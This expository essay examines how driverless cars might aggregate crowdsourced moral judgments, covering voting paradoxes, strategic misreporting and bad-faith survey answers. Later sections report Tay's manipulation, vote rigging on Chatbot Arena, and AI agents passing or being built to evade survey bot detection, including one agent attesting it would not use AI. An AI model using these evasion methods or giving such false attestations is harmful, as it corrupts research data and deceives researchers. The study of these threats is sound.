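| Majority vote | Which option scores higher | Spares the adults, 2 votes to 1 |
| Averaged weights | How much each feature counts | Spares the children, 2.4 to 2.1 |
| Median of each weight | How much each feature counts, ignoring extremes | Spares the adults, 2.1 to 2.0 |
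| One respondent picked at random | That person's choice | Spares the adults two times in three |

Majority voting requires only each person's choice. Nobody has to decide whether B, with a score of 1.6, cares more than A, with 0.6, and people with strong feelings get the same say as everyone else, as they do in most elections. If respondents are competent and independent, Condorcet's theorem also gives a reason to trust the majority.

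However, C is almost indifferent, and a majority vote lets C's faint preference defeat B's strong one. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that strictly giving each person one vote can lead to a tyranny of the majority. He also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that a slight, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

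How persuasive this is depends on why B feels strongly. When people vote on something that will happen to them, a strong preference usually means they have a lot to lose. But none of the three respondents is on the crossing. B's 1.6 reflects a conviction about strangers, and it is not obvious that a car should give more weight to people with firmer convictions. If the verdict is meant as evidence of what is right, strength of feeling matters only if people with stronger views are right more often. If the verdict is a compromise, the case for averaging is better, because B would presumably mind losing much more than C would.

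### Three options and no clear winner

With two options, counting heads has an obvious meaning. With three, it has several. Suppose the car can stay on course, swerve left or hit a wall, and each option kills somebody different. Fioravanti and colleagues give a pattern of votes that fits 11 respondents:

| Respondents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stay | Left | Wall |
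| 2 | Left | Stay | Wall |
| 3 | Left | Wall | Stay |
| 2 | Wall | Stay | Left |

In two-way votes, staying on course beats each of the other options by 6 to 5. But swerving left has the most first choices, and it wins under the Borda rule, with 14 points to 12 for staying and 7 for the wall, and under any other rule that gives more points for each higher place. A designer who thinks the car should never choose an option that loses a two-way vote would make it stay on course, while one who wants everyone's full ranking to count would make it swerve left.

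Sometimes no option wins all its two-way contests. Condorcet discovered this in the 18th century, and three respondents are enough to show it:

| Respondent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Wall | Stay | Left |
| Emil | Stay | Left | Wall |
| Fay | Left | Wall | Stay |

Dina and Fay prefer hitting the wall to staying on course, Dina and Emil prefer staying on course to swerving left, and Emil and Fay prefer swerving left to hitting the wall. The majority preferences therefore form a circle, although each person's ranking is coherent. If the software compares the wall with staying on course and then compares the winner with swerving left, the car swerves left. If it compares staying on course with swerving left first, the car hits the wall. The programmer therefore decides who dies by picking the order of the comparisons, perhaps without giving that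 order any thought.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods can't avoid this kind of trouble altogether. His theorem concerns methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without cycles. It shows that no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
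- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda rule breaks the second condition, which is why removing losing options can change its winner. Two-way majority votes satisfy all three but can produce a cycle. A designer choosing a voting method therefore has to give up one reasonable demand, and can't use Arrow's theorem to decide which one matters least when lives are at stake.

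### What a single scale assumes

The voting-based car avoids cycles by giving every option a single number. If the wall scores higher than staying, and staying scores higher than swerving left, the wall must score higher than swerving left. Fioravanti and colleagues show that this works for a family of models in which a person's view of each option varies randomly around a typical value. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averaged scores, because they include the strength of people's preferences, which rankings leave out.

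However, if Dina, Emil and Fay each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, every option gets three points. To break the tie, the designer has to assume that the program can measure how strongly each person feels and compare those measurements between people. Even then, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative to whatever the car does.

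A single scale also assumes that enough of one thing can always make up for another. If a dog has a weight of 0.1 and a person has a weight of 0.7, eight dogs outweigh one person. Some respondents would say that no number of dogs could. Baum calls such commitments protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. He imagines one person who would absolutely forbid excessive pollution and another who would absolutely forbid restrictions on how people drive. Software can't average these views if it treats both as infinitely strong, and limiting their strength would misrepresent both people's beliefs.

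### When a unanimous preference loses

Under either majority voting or averaged weights, if A, B and C all favoured the adults, the car would spare the adults. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that a sensible-looking refinement can remove this reassuring property.

Researchers usually collect moral opinions in simplified scenarios, but a machine in the real world may be short of time or information, which makes some ways of judging an action less reliable than others. It therefore seems reasonable to give a moral theory less weight wherever its judgments depend on predictions the machine can't make well.

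Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that could save many people with diabetes, and another contains an unconscious patient. The robot can save only one room. Suppose 60% of people judge actions purely by their consequences, while 40% follow moral rules where a rule applies and calculate consequences where none does. The two theories score the options as follows:

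| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences only (60%) | 1 | 0 |
| Rules first (40%) | 4 | 3 |
| Average before adjustment | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Average after adjustment | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Both theories favour the insulin. But the robot is bad at predicting, so it cuts the weight of every score that depends on a prediction to a tenth. Both scores for the insulin depend on predictions, so their relative weights stay at 60% and 40%. For saving the patient, only the first theory's score depends on a prediction, because the second theory's score comes from a rule about saving lives. The weights for that option become 0.06 and 0.4, or about 13% and 87% after rescaling to 100%. Its average score rises to 2.6, and the robot saves the patient. If everyone holds one of these two theories, the robot has rejected the option that everyone prefers.

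Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods, including weighted averages, if the context can change each option's weights separately. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Women can have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, if they are more likely than men to apply to the departments that reject most applicants. In the robot's case, the insulin scores higher in both rows, but its average depends mostly on the row with low scores, while the patient's depends mostly on the row with high scores.

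Szabo and Modgil think the result shows the limits of methods that ignore context, rather than a mistake. However, their example depends on where each theory's scale starts. If we add one point to both of the first theory's scores, that theory still favors the insulin by the same margin, but the insulin now wins overall by 2.8 to 2.7. With fixed weights, the added point would make no difference. A designer who adjusts the weights option by option therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero. The Moral Machine can't supply them, because a choice between two outcomes reveals only the difference between their scores.

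### Decisions that come before the vote

Seth Baum argues that designers have to decide three things before a machine can follow society's views: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He calls these standing, measurement and aggregation.

His examples come from ordinary driving rather than crashes. A fast journey is good for a car's occupants, while an energy-efficient one is better for almost everybody else. If the car learns how to drive from its occupants, it gives no standing to the people who breathe its pollution, including people who aren't born yet. It is just as hard to decide how to measure people's views. Some environmentalists drive fast, so a car that learns from their driving will drive fast, while a car that learns from their answers about how people ought to drive will save energy. Both methods are simple to build, and a designer could argue that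 either one finds the person's true view.

The Moral Machine raises similar questions about combining views. If every visitor has one vote, the country that supplied nearly a fifth of them has far more influence than most. Giving each country one vote avoids this, but makes a visitor from a small country count for much more than a visitor from a large one. Baum compares voting by country to the United States Senate, where each state has two seats whatever its population.

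Designers can't avoid these questions by putting them to the crowd, because they would first have to decide who belongs to the crowd. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in several countries began with a vote among men.

Some of these decisions are hard to recognise as moral decisions. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) examine how a car's vision software decides what is in front of it. The software estimates probabilities and normally accepts the most likely answer, which amounts to treating every mistake as equally bad. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that a patch of the image is empty street and a 40% chance that it is a dog. If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the opposite mistake, calling the patch street has an expected harm of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and calling it a dog has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The car should therefore treat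 the patch as a dog, even though it is more likely to be street.

Chan and colleagues asked the public how bad different mistakes would be and collected 5,045 responses. Answers depended on whether people took the perspective of a passenger or of someone outside the car, and also differed between men and women. These differences affected how reliably the software detected pedestrians dangerously close to the car. Whose views count can therefore affect which pedestrians the car detects, before any dilemma arises. The researchers neither recommend nor reject using these numbers in real cars.

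### Where the moral theory went

Many designers use crowdsourcing to avoid choosing a moral theory. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that combining people's views still relies on a moral theory and only makes it harder to see. A machine has to combine moral considerations, such as privacy and historical truth, as well as people's views. Even with a vote, someone must decide how those considerations fit together.

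They illustrate this with a content moderation program that has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked, injured child. Removing it has one point in its favour, the protection of children. Leaving it up has two, because the image is historically important and in the public domain. If the program counts favourable points, it leaves the photograph up. If any objection is enough to rule out an option, neither is permissible, since each has something against it. Even with all the relevant facts, the program needs a rule for combining them.

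The voting-based car decides by adding up weighted features, which assumes that moral considerations add together. Respondents supplied the weights, but the designers chose addition, and many moral theories reject it. Someone who believes in strict rights, for example, would not let any benefit to others, however large, override one person's right.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, makes the case for voting methods. Social choice is the study of how groups can turn individual opinions into joint decisions. Developers who train language models on many people's ratings are already combining opinions, often without drawing on this research, which provides precise tests for a method. One test the paper emphasises is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't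 change the result in any important way. Suppose 60 of 100 people want the car to swerve and 40 want it to stay on course. If the software lists two almost identical ways of swerving and the 60 split evenly between them, staying on course wins under plurality with 40 votes to 30 for each way of swerving, a mistake that a designer who knew about the test would have avoided.

Baum and Slavkovik agree that this test is fairly uncontroversial. They are less sure about anonymity, the requirement that it shouldn't matter who cast which vote, because some people may deserve more say on some questions. The participants in the food donation project evidently thought so when they gave the nonprofit's staff the largest share of the votes.

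Social choice theory can show what each method sacrifices, but the designer still has to decide which sacrifice is acceptable. Even so, a designer who follows the crowd has less power than one who writes all the rules, because most reasonable methods give the same answer when opinion is one-sided. Most of the designer's remaining power is over cases where people disagree, which are also the cases that made crowdsourcing attractive.

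### Rights and laws as limits

Designers can also keep some questions away from the crowd. Baum and Slavkovik describe a person who thinks nudity is wrong and wants a phone to block images of it. If the phone followed the average view of all users, it would override this person on a private matter. In shared systems, a doctor or an elected representative might have a similar right to block a decision.

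Giving even two people such rights can conflict with a unanimous preference, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. He imagined a single copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a less inhibited man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man decides only about his own reading, the second man reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the prude to read it.

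Other limits protect the people a machine might harm. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set one in 2017. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises it as forbidding any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich, Christoph Lütge, one of the commission's 14 members, was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He replied that it should not decide by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

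The rule goes against the Moral Machine's results, though not against those of Bigman and Gray, whose participants mostly chose to ignore age when they had that option. But the rule doesn't depend on what most people want, because if old people have a right not to be valued less than others, a larger majority against them doesn't weaken that right.

Germany made the rule law in 2021. Under its Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh people by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one person or another. According to the government's bill, EU approval rules still assumed a human driver. The European Commission has since filled this gap with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. As adopted, these requirements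 contain the same ban and also forbid putting occupants' lives above those of people outside the vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026, and both regulations are in force.

A ban like this can reverse the crowd's verdict. Without its extra weight for children, the summary model of A, B and C scores the three adults at 2.1 and the two children at 1.4, so the car spares the adults. On a strict reading, the Moral Machine's 18 kinds of human character would all need the same weight, and researchers could not use most of what they learned from the site about whom to spare.

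The designer also has to remove age carefully. Deleting it from the data before fitting the weights would make B's choice to spare two people instead of three look like a sign that B doesn't care much about numbers. It is better to fit the weights with age included and then ignore the weight for age.

The voting-based car is meant to follow a vote only where the law leaves the matter open, but a law can rule out one reason for choosing without supplying another. If the law forbids choosing by age, and the only difference between two options is that one kills a child and the other an old man, the designer still has to decide whether the car should stay on course or choose at random.

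## Guarding against answers given in bad faith

The voting-based car follows its respondents' answers where the law leaves a choice open, so its designers have to assume that people meant what they clicked. Suppose four visitors to a survey site all choose to run over an old man rather than a dog. One sincerely believes that the dog matters more. Another clicks the left-hand picture every time to finish quickly. A third finds the choice funny, and the fourth belongs to an online group that has agreed to make the survey look ridiculous. The program receives the same answer from all four, so it cannot distinguish the sincere one from the others.

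Condorcet's theorem applies only to sincere voters, so the last three answers are no evidence of what is right. They don't belong in a compromise either, since the others would be making concessions to a view that nobody holds.

### Which bad answers cancel out

Careless answers do little damage if they are random. If a tenth of visitors click without looking, their fitted weights will average close to zero, and every weight in the summary model will shrink by about a tenth. The car picks the option with the highest score, and shrinking all the scores in proportion doesn't change which one is highest.

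Careless people don't always answer at random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of human ratings of the kind that developers use to train language models. Raters who contradicted themselves also leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such a filter would also remove some conscientious people, because they too contradict themselves when a question is hard.

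People who answer to protect their reputation also tend to skew their answers in the same direction. In *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Hill and Garner review studies that compared direct questions with indirect ones, which let people reveal a view without openly admitting it. About 30% of Americans hid their opposition to affirmative action (41% of liberals and 14% of conservatives), and 31% hid a wish to restrict immigration. A larger sample would not remove this error. But an insincere answer isn't always worse. Someone who is ashamed of his prejudice against homeless people and answers as if he didn't have it may give the car better guidance than if he answered honestly.

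A strategic answer misstates a respondent's view to move the combined result towards that view. Strategic answers cancel only if people on opposite sides happen to exaggerate by offsetting amounts. Answers from an organised group don't cancel at all, and the number needed to change a majority verdict depends on the size of the lead. If 1,000 honest people split 520 to 480, 41 false answers reverse the result, but if they split 745 to 255, it takes 491.

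Sincere prejudice is a different problem, because the person answers in good faith. Someone who believes that old people's lives matter less will pass any test of honesty or attention. Other respondents will usually outvote those who hold a prejudice, unless most people share it. Designers can deal with it only by judging the content of the answers, as German lawmakers did when they forbade cars to choose between people by age.

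### How one person can capture an average

Suppose ten people each report how much extra weight a car should give to children. Nine report +1 and one reports −10. The mean is (9 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.1, so a car that used the mean would give children slightly less weight, although nine of the ten people wanted it to give them more. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is still +1.

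The program fits larger weights to people who answer more predictably. Unless the designers have set a limit, a visitor to the Moral Machine who sacrifices the child in every dilemma can therefore end up with an extreme weight, even though visitors can't type in a weight like −10 themselves.

Small lies can work too. In the example with respondents A, B and C, the car used the averaged weights and spared two children over three adults by 2.4 to 2.1, although A wanted to spare the adults. A's honest answers give children an extra weight of 0.2. If A answers as though that weight were −0.4, the average extra weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the car spares the adults by 2.1 to 2.0. B might respond by claiming an extra weight of 2.5 instead of 1.0, which raises the average to 0.8 and makes the car spare the children again. Because the same weights decide every crash, these lies can also change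 who dies in other dilemmas. The car will now spare one child over two adults, by 1.5 to 1.4, whereas with honest answers it would have spared the two adults, by 1.4 to 1.2.

Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer in bad faith, since its creators never promised to build the visitors' answers into cars. If a regulator announced that the next survey would guide how real vehicles behave, cyclists' groups and trucking companies would have a reason to tell their members and employees how to answer.

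### When a majority exaggerates

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out what happens when whole groups answer strategically and the designer averages their weights. They assume a majority and a minority, each with a single shared view. They treat each respondent's weights as an arrow. Weights of 0.7 per person and 0.5 per child, for example, give an arrow that goes 0.7 across and 0.5 up. Doubling both weights makes the arrow longer but doesn't change any choice, so only its direction matters. They therefore scale every arrow to a length of 1, so that nobody gains influence by reporting larger weights.

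The angle between two groups' arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the share on which the groups disagree equals the angle divided by 180 degrees. Groups whose arrows are at right angles disagree on half the dilemmas, and groups whose arrows are opposite disagree on all of them.

The car follows the average arrow, which lies between the two groups' arrows but closer to the majority's. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If the minority is 30% of the population and its arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average goes 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's. The tangent of the angle between the average and the majority's arrow is then 0.3 ÷ 0.7, so the angle is 23.2 degrees. The minority wins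 23.2 ÷ 90, or about 26%, of the disputes. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree on | Disputes a 30% minority wins if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

Honest averaging is better for this minority than a majority vote, under which it would lose every dispute. But the minority's share is always below 30%, and it falls furthest when the groups disagree most, which is when a minority most needs protection.

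The majority can take away even this share by misreporting its views. In the right-angle case, its members report an arrow tilted 25.4 degrees away from the minority's. The sine of that angle is 3/7, so the majority's sideways pull is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, which cancels the minority's. The average then points in the majority's true direction, and the majority wins every dispute. The tilted arrow and the true one give different answers on 25.4 ÷ 180 of all dilemmas, so the majority's members misreport their view only about one time in seven.

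The minority has no better reply than the truth, which already pulls sideways as hard as any report it could give. The situation is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither group can do better by changing only its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is an equilibrium in which each group settles on one definite report, the majority wins 100% of the disputes.

Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true views is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population. For a 30% minority the limit is 154.6°, so the majority wins everything in all five rows of the table. For a 45% minority the limit falls to about 125°. Beyond the limit, at least one group would always gain by changing its answer, so the car's weights would depend on when the designers stopped collecting answers.

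Real crowds don't divide into two uniform groups, and one visitor among a million has so little influence that few would bother to work out the best lie. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't have to conspire, because the same lie benefits each of them, but they do have to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Anyone answering a second survey could estimate both from the published results of the first. Strategic answers do the most damage when the verdict is meant as a compromise, because they can get the majority everything it would have won in a majority vote.

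### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting their ranking. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any such rules exist. If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if it always follows one particular person's ranking.

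In the example of the 11 respondents who ranked staying on course, swerving left and hitting a wall, swerving left won under the Borda rule with 14 points, to 12 for staying and 7 for the wall. Four of the respondents ranked staying first, swerving left second and the wall last. If three of them pretend to prefer the wall to swerving left, the scores become 12 for staying, 11 for swerving left and 10 for the wall, and the car stays on course as they wanted. This is risky, because a few more false votes for the wall would make the car hit it, which six of the 11 consider the worst option.

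A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting against your own preference can never help the option you prefer. Each Moral Machine dilemma has two options, but the voting-based car can still be manipulated because its program uses every answer to fit weights for all future dilemmas. A visitor can therefore answer one question falsely to influence the car's decision in another dilemma.

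Developers who train language models on human feedback have the same problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how developers combine their ratings. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained system almost arbitrarily poor for the group by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. They also used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that a fully strategyproof method can perform badly even when everyone is honest. With ten raters, for example, it may achieve only a tenth of the benefit of the best possible system. These are worst cases and don't show how often raters actually lie.

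Wojtowicz and colleagues report a more hopeful result. As raters' choices become perfectly predictable, raters can still lie about which output is better, but not about how strongly they prefer it. In that limit, the usual training method becomes a separate vote on each issue, which is strategyproof, meaning that raters cannot gain by lying. Much of the danger therefore comes from letting raters exaggerate the strength of their preferences.

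### What it costs to limit a liar's influence

Taking the median of each weight protects against exaggeration. If fewer than half of the respondents lie, they can't push a median outside the range of the honest answers. But in the two-group model, a 70% majority supplies the median of every weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. When the weights were averaged, the majority had to lie to get that result.

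Using the median doesn't always remove the incentive to lie, either. Suppose a new respondent, D, replaces B. D gives a weight of 0.1 per person and an extra 0.2 per child, so in a choice between four adults and three children, D would spare the children, by 0.9 to 0.4. The honest medians are 0.7 and 0.2, so the car spares the adults, by 2.8 to 2.7. If D claims an extra weight of 1 per child, the second median rises to 0.3 and the car spares the children, by 3.0 to 2.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a median-based method for training language models that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best possible system as the numbers of raters and answers grow. However, they had to assume that the system can adjust its average behaviour on each feature independently of the others, which a car choosing between two particular crashes can't do.

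A car could instead pick one respondent at random and follow that person's weights. Respondents would then have no reason to lie, because their answers would matter only if they were picked, and then they would want the car to follow their true weights. A 30% minority would also win 30% of its disputes. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have nevertheless found this method unattractive, since it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person picked. It also doesn't protect against malice. In the example with ten people, the one who reported −10 would decide a tenth of all crashes. If the manufacturer picked one person for the whole fleet, this person would have a one in ten chance of deciding all of them.

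Designers can also limit the size of each person's weights. If every weight must be between −1 and 1, the average of the ten reports is 0.8 instead of −0.1. But a sincere and very strong conviction then counts no more than a moderate one. The limit also can't stop people from misreporting the direction of their views, which is the only way the majority misreports in Feffer and colleagues' model.

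Another approach is to reward honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for questions that have no answer key. In the best known, Bayesian truth serum, people predict what others will say and earn more for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting raters' influence or pay over time so that truthful raters end up with more. Money may persuade a bored worker to take care, but it is unlikely to deter someone who wants to sabotage the survey.

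### Organised abuse and artificial respondents

All of these methods assume that each set of answers comes from a different person. A group with enough accounts can shift a median, win a random draw and stay within any limit on weights.

In 2016 Microsoft released on Twitter an experimental chatbot called Tay, which learned from the public. Within a day users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the company's apology two days after the launch. Tay wasn't combining moral judgments, and users made it post some of the worst messages by telling it to repeat them. But like the Moral Machine site, it was open to everyone, and a small, determined group had far more effect than its numbers justified.

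Crowd votes can also be rigged. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested attacks on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's position.

False answers used to require people, or crude programs that were easy to spot. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that answers in character as a person of a given age, education and politics. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents on average,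 between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. An attacker would still need accounts with the polling company, and the company would have to select them, but a website that anyone can visit has neither barrier.

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed attention checks to catch careless or confused people. The checks fail against an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, because it reads every instruction. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on three small, freely available models through a test survey 600 times, and the agents passed the attention checks on its text and image pages in every run.

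Commercial agents are sometimes less willing to fill in surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three and found that some refused, in one case because surveys ask for personal opinions. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 attempts at one survey, and in all seven it chose the answer that it could not guarantee it would not use AI. But someone who wants to corrupt a survey can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

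Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study whose detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 answers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the study and built the tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

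The best evidence on AI agents answering surveys comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tried their tests for detecting agents on 211 people taking the survey in person, and only 2.4% failed any of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, although some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. MTurk's average was well above the in-person average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the suspect answers. Undetected agents can therefore change a crowd's verdict on a moral question.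 A thousand agents running the same model are also likely to share its mistakes, so they add far less evidence than a thousand people would.

The most effective test measured how people type, so it can't be used when respondents only click on pictures. The answers themselves reveal much less. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing methods were little better than chance at identifying surveys completed entirely by agents. A new method that looks for patterns across a respondent's answers raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A site like the Moral Machine would probably have to add written questions or other tests, and would lose some of the visitors who came for a quick game.

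Identity checks make it harder for one person to answer repeatedly, but the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people buy and sell MTurk worker identities on Facebook. A verified person can also pass the questions to a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. The study was run on Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". Identity checks also take away anonymity, which may make people more inclined to hide unpopular views.

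Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could beat their tests. The tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen the survey, but never caught one whose designer knew all the tests. That agent took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1, so the researchers conclude that nobody could make money this way. But someone who wants to change the verdict doesn't need to make money. At that price, 52 false answers, enough to change the result of any of Westwood's seven polls, would cost about $324.

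Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that attackers can't prepare for them. This is sensible for an ordinary survey but awkward for one that decides whom a car should hit. The public would want to know whose answers the designers threw out and why, but publishing the tests would help future attackers pass them.

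## Testing the rule on dilemmas nobody was asked about

Even if every respondent is human, careful and honest, and the program has fitted their weights accurately, the car can still encounter a crash unlike any they judged. Its software will score the options anyway, because multiplying features by weights always produces a number. How well that number reflects the respondents' views depends on what is new about the crash.

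### Five kinds of novelty

A rule interpolates when it is applied to a dilemma that falls between cases people judged, and extrapolates when it extends a pattern beyond those cases. Sometimes the judged cases provide no basis for an answer, but the rule still gives one.

| What is new | Example | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of known features | Two executives and a cat, or a pregnant woman crossing illegally | Interpolates |
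| A value outside the range asked about | Groups of 40, when respondents judged groups of up to five | Extrapolates |
| A feature nobody recorded | The car had told the pedestrians it was safe to cross | Has nothing to go on, and ignores the feature |
| An option or kind of being nobody considered | A manoeuvre that injures people without killing them, or a horse in the road | Has nothing to go on until a designer picks a known category for it |
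| A question on which people have no settled view | A choice that people answer differently from one day to the next | Interpolates between answers that may not last |

The least novel kind of new dilemma combines familiar features in a new way. It still counts as a known dilemma because researchers varied every feature in it, and the 98.2% match between the summary model and the individual models comes entirely from dilemmas like this. Interpolation can go wrong, as it did with the simple rule under which a car would run over a baby to save a cat, but researchers found that mistake in answers they already had.

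Extrapolation is riskier. Suppose a driverless fuel tanker must hit either a bus carrying 40 adults or a bus carrying 24 children. The summary model of A, B and C, the three invented respondents, gives each person a weight of 0.7 and each child an extra 0.5. The adults score 28 and the children 28.8, so the tanker spares the children. The same weights favour three children over five adults, by 3.6 to 3.5. The respondents might agree with that choice, but that doesn't mean they would accept 16 extra deaths when the ratio of children to adults is the same. The model also gives an imaginary person with the average weights a 54% chance of sparing the three children and a 79% chance of sparing the 24, only because there are eight times as many people on each side.

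A new option may have consequences that the features can't describe. Every outcome on the Moral Machine kills somebody, so the data can't show how much weight people would give an injury. If one manoeuvre would kill a single pedestrian and another would paralyse five, the rule chooses the second because it counts all six people as spared. Many people might agree with that choice, but nobody asked them about injuries. The designer also has to choose a label for any new kind of being. If the designer labels a horse as a "dog", it gets a dog's weight through the designer's moral judgment rather than the crowd's.

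A language model accepts any phrase, so it doesn't need labels. Delphi, the model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, rated "becoming a robot" as bad and "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* It is hard to say whose opinion the cyborg rating reflects.

When people have no settled view, they still give the program answers, but those answers may depend on small details of how the survey is run. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people each judge two of 135 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. Some participants then saw how the forum's users had divided, without any of their arguments, and everyone judged the same disputes again. Among people who saw the division, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed sides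 or became less confident, against 5.3% in the control group. Of those who could still become more confident, 25.9% did so after seeing the division, against 8.6% in the control group. Most judgments were therefore fairly firm, but a noticeable minority depended on whether people knew what others thought. Visitors to the Moral Machine saw a summary of other people's choices only after judging their own dilemmas, if at all, so a survey that showed the division first might produce different weights.

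### A promise that has no weight

Nothing in the car's calculations shows that the feature is missing. In the familiar example, the summary model scores the three adults at 2.1 and the two children at 2.4, so the car spares the children. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.62.

Now suppose the car has a display, which signalled to the three adults that it was safe to cross. They stepped into the road because of this, and then the brakes failed. Many people would say that these adults now have a claim on the car that the children don't. But there is no weight for an assurance, because no respondent judged a dilemma that contained one. The software still represents the adults as three people, none of them children, so their score is still 2.1, the children's is 2.4, and the probability is 0.62.

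The 0.62 expresses uncertainty only about how consistently people choose when they consider the recorded features, so it would be the same whether the assurance mattered enormously or not at all.

A small weight, anything above 0.1 per person, would change the decision. If respondents on average gave an extra 0.2 to each person who had relied on the car's assurance, the adults would score 2.7 and the car would spare them. The car behaves as if the weight were zero, just as it would if researchers had asked a million people and found that assurances didn't matter to any of them.

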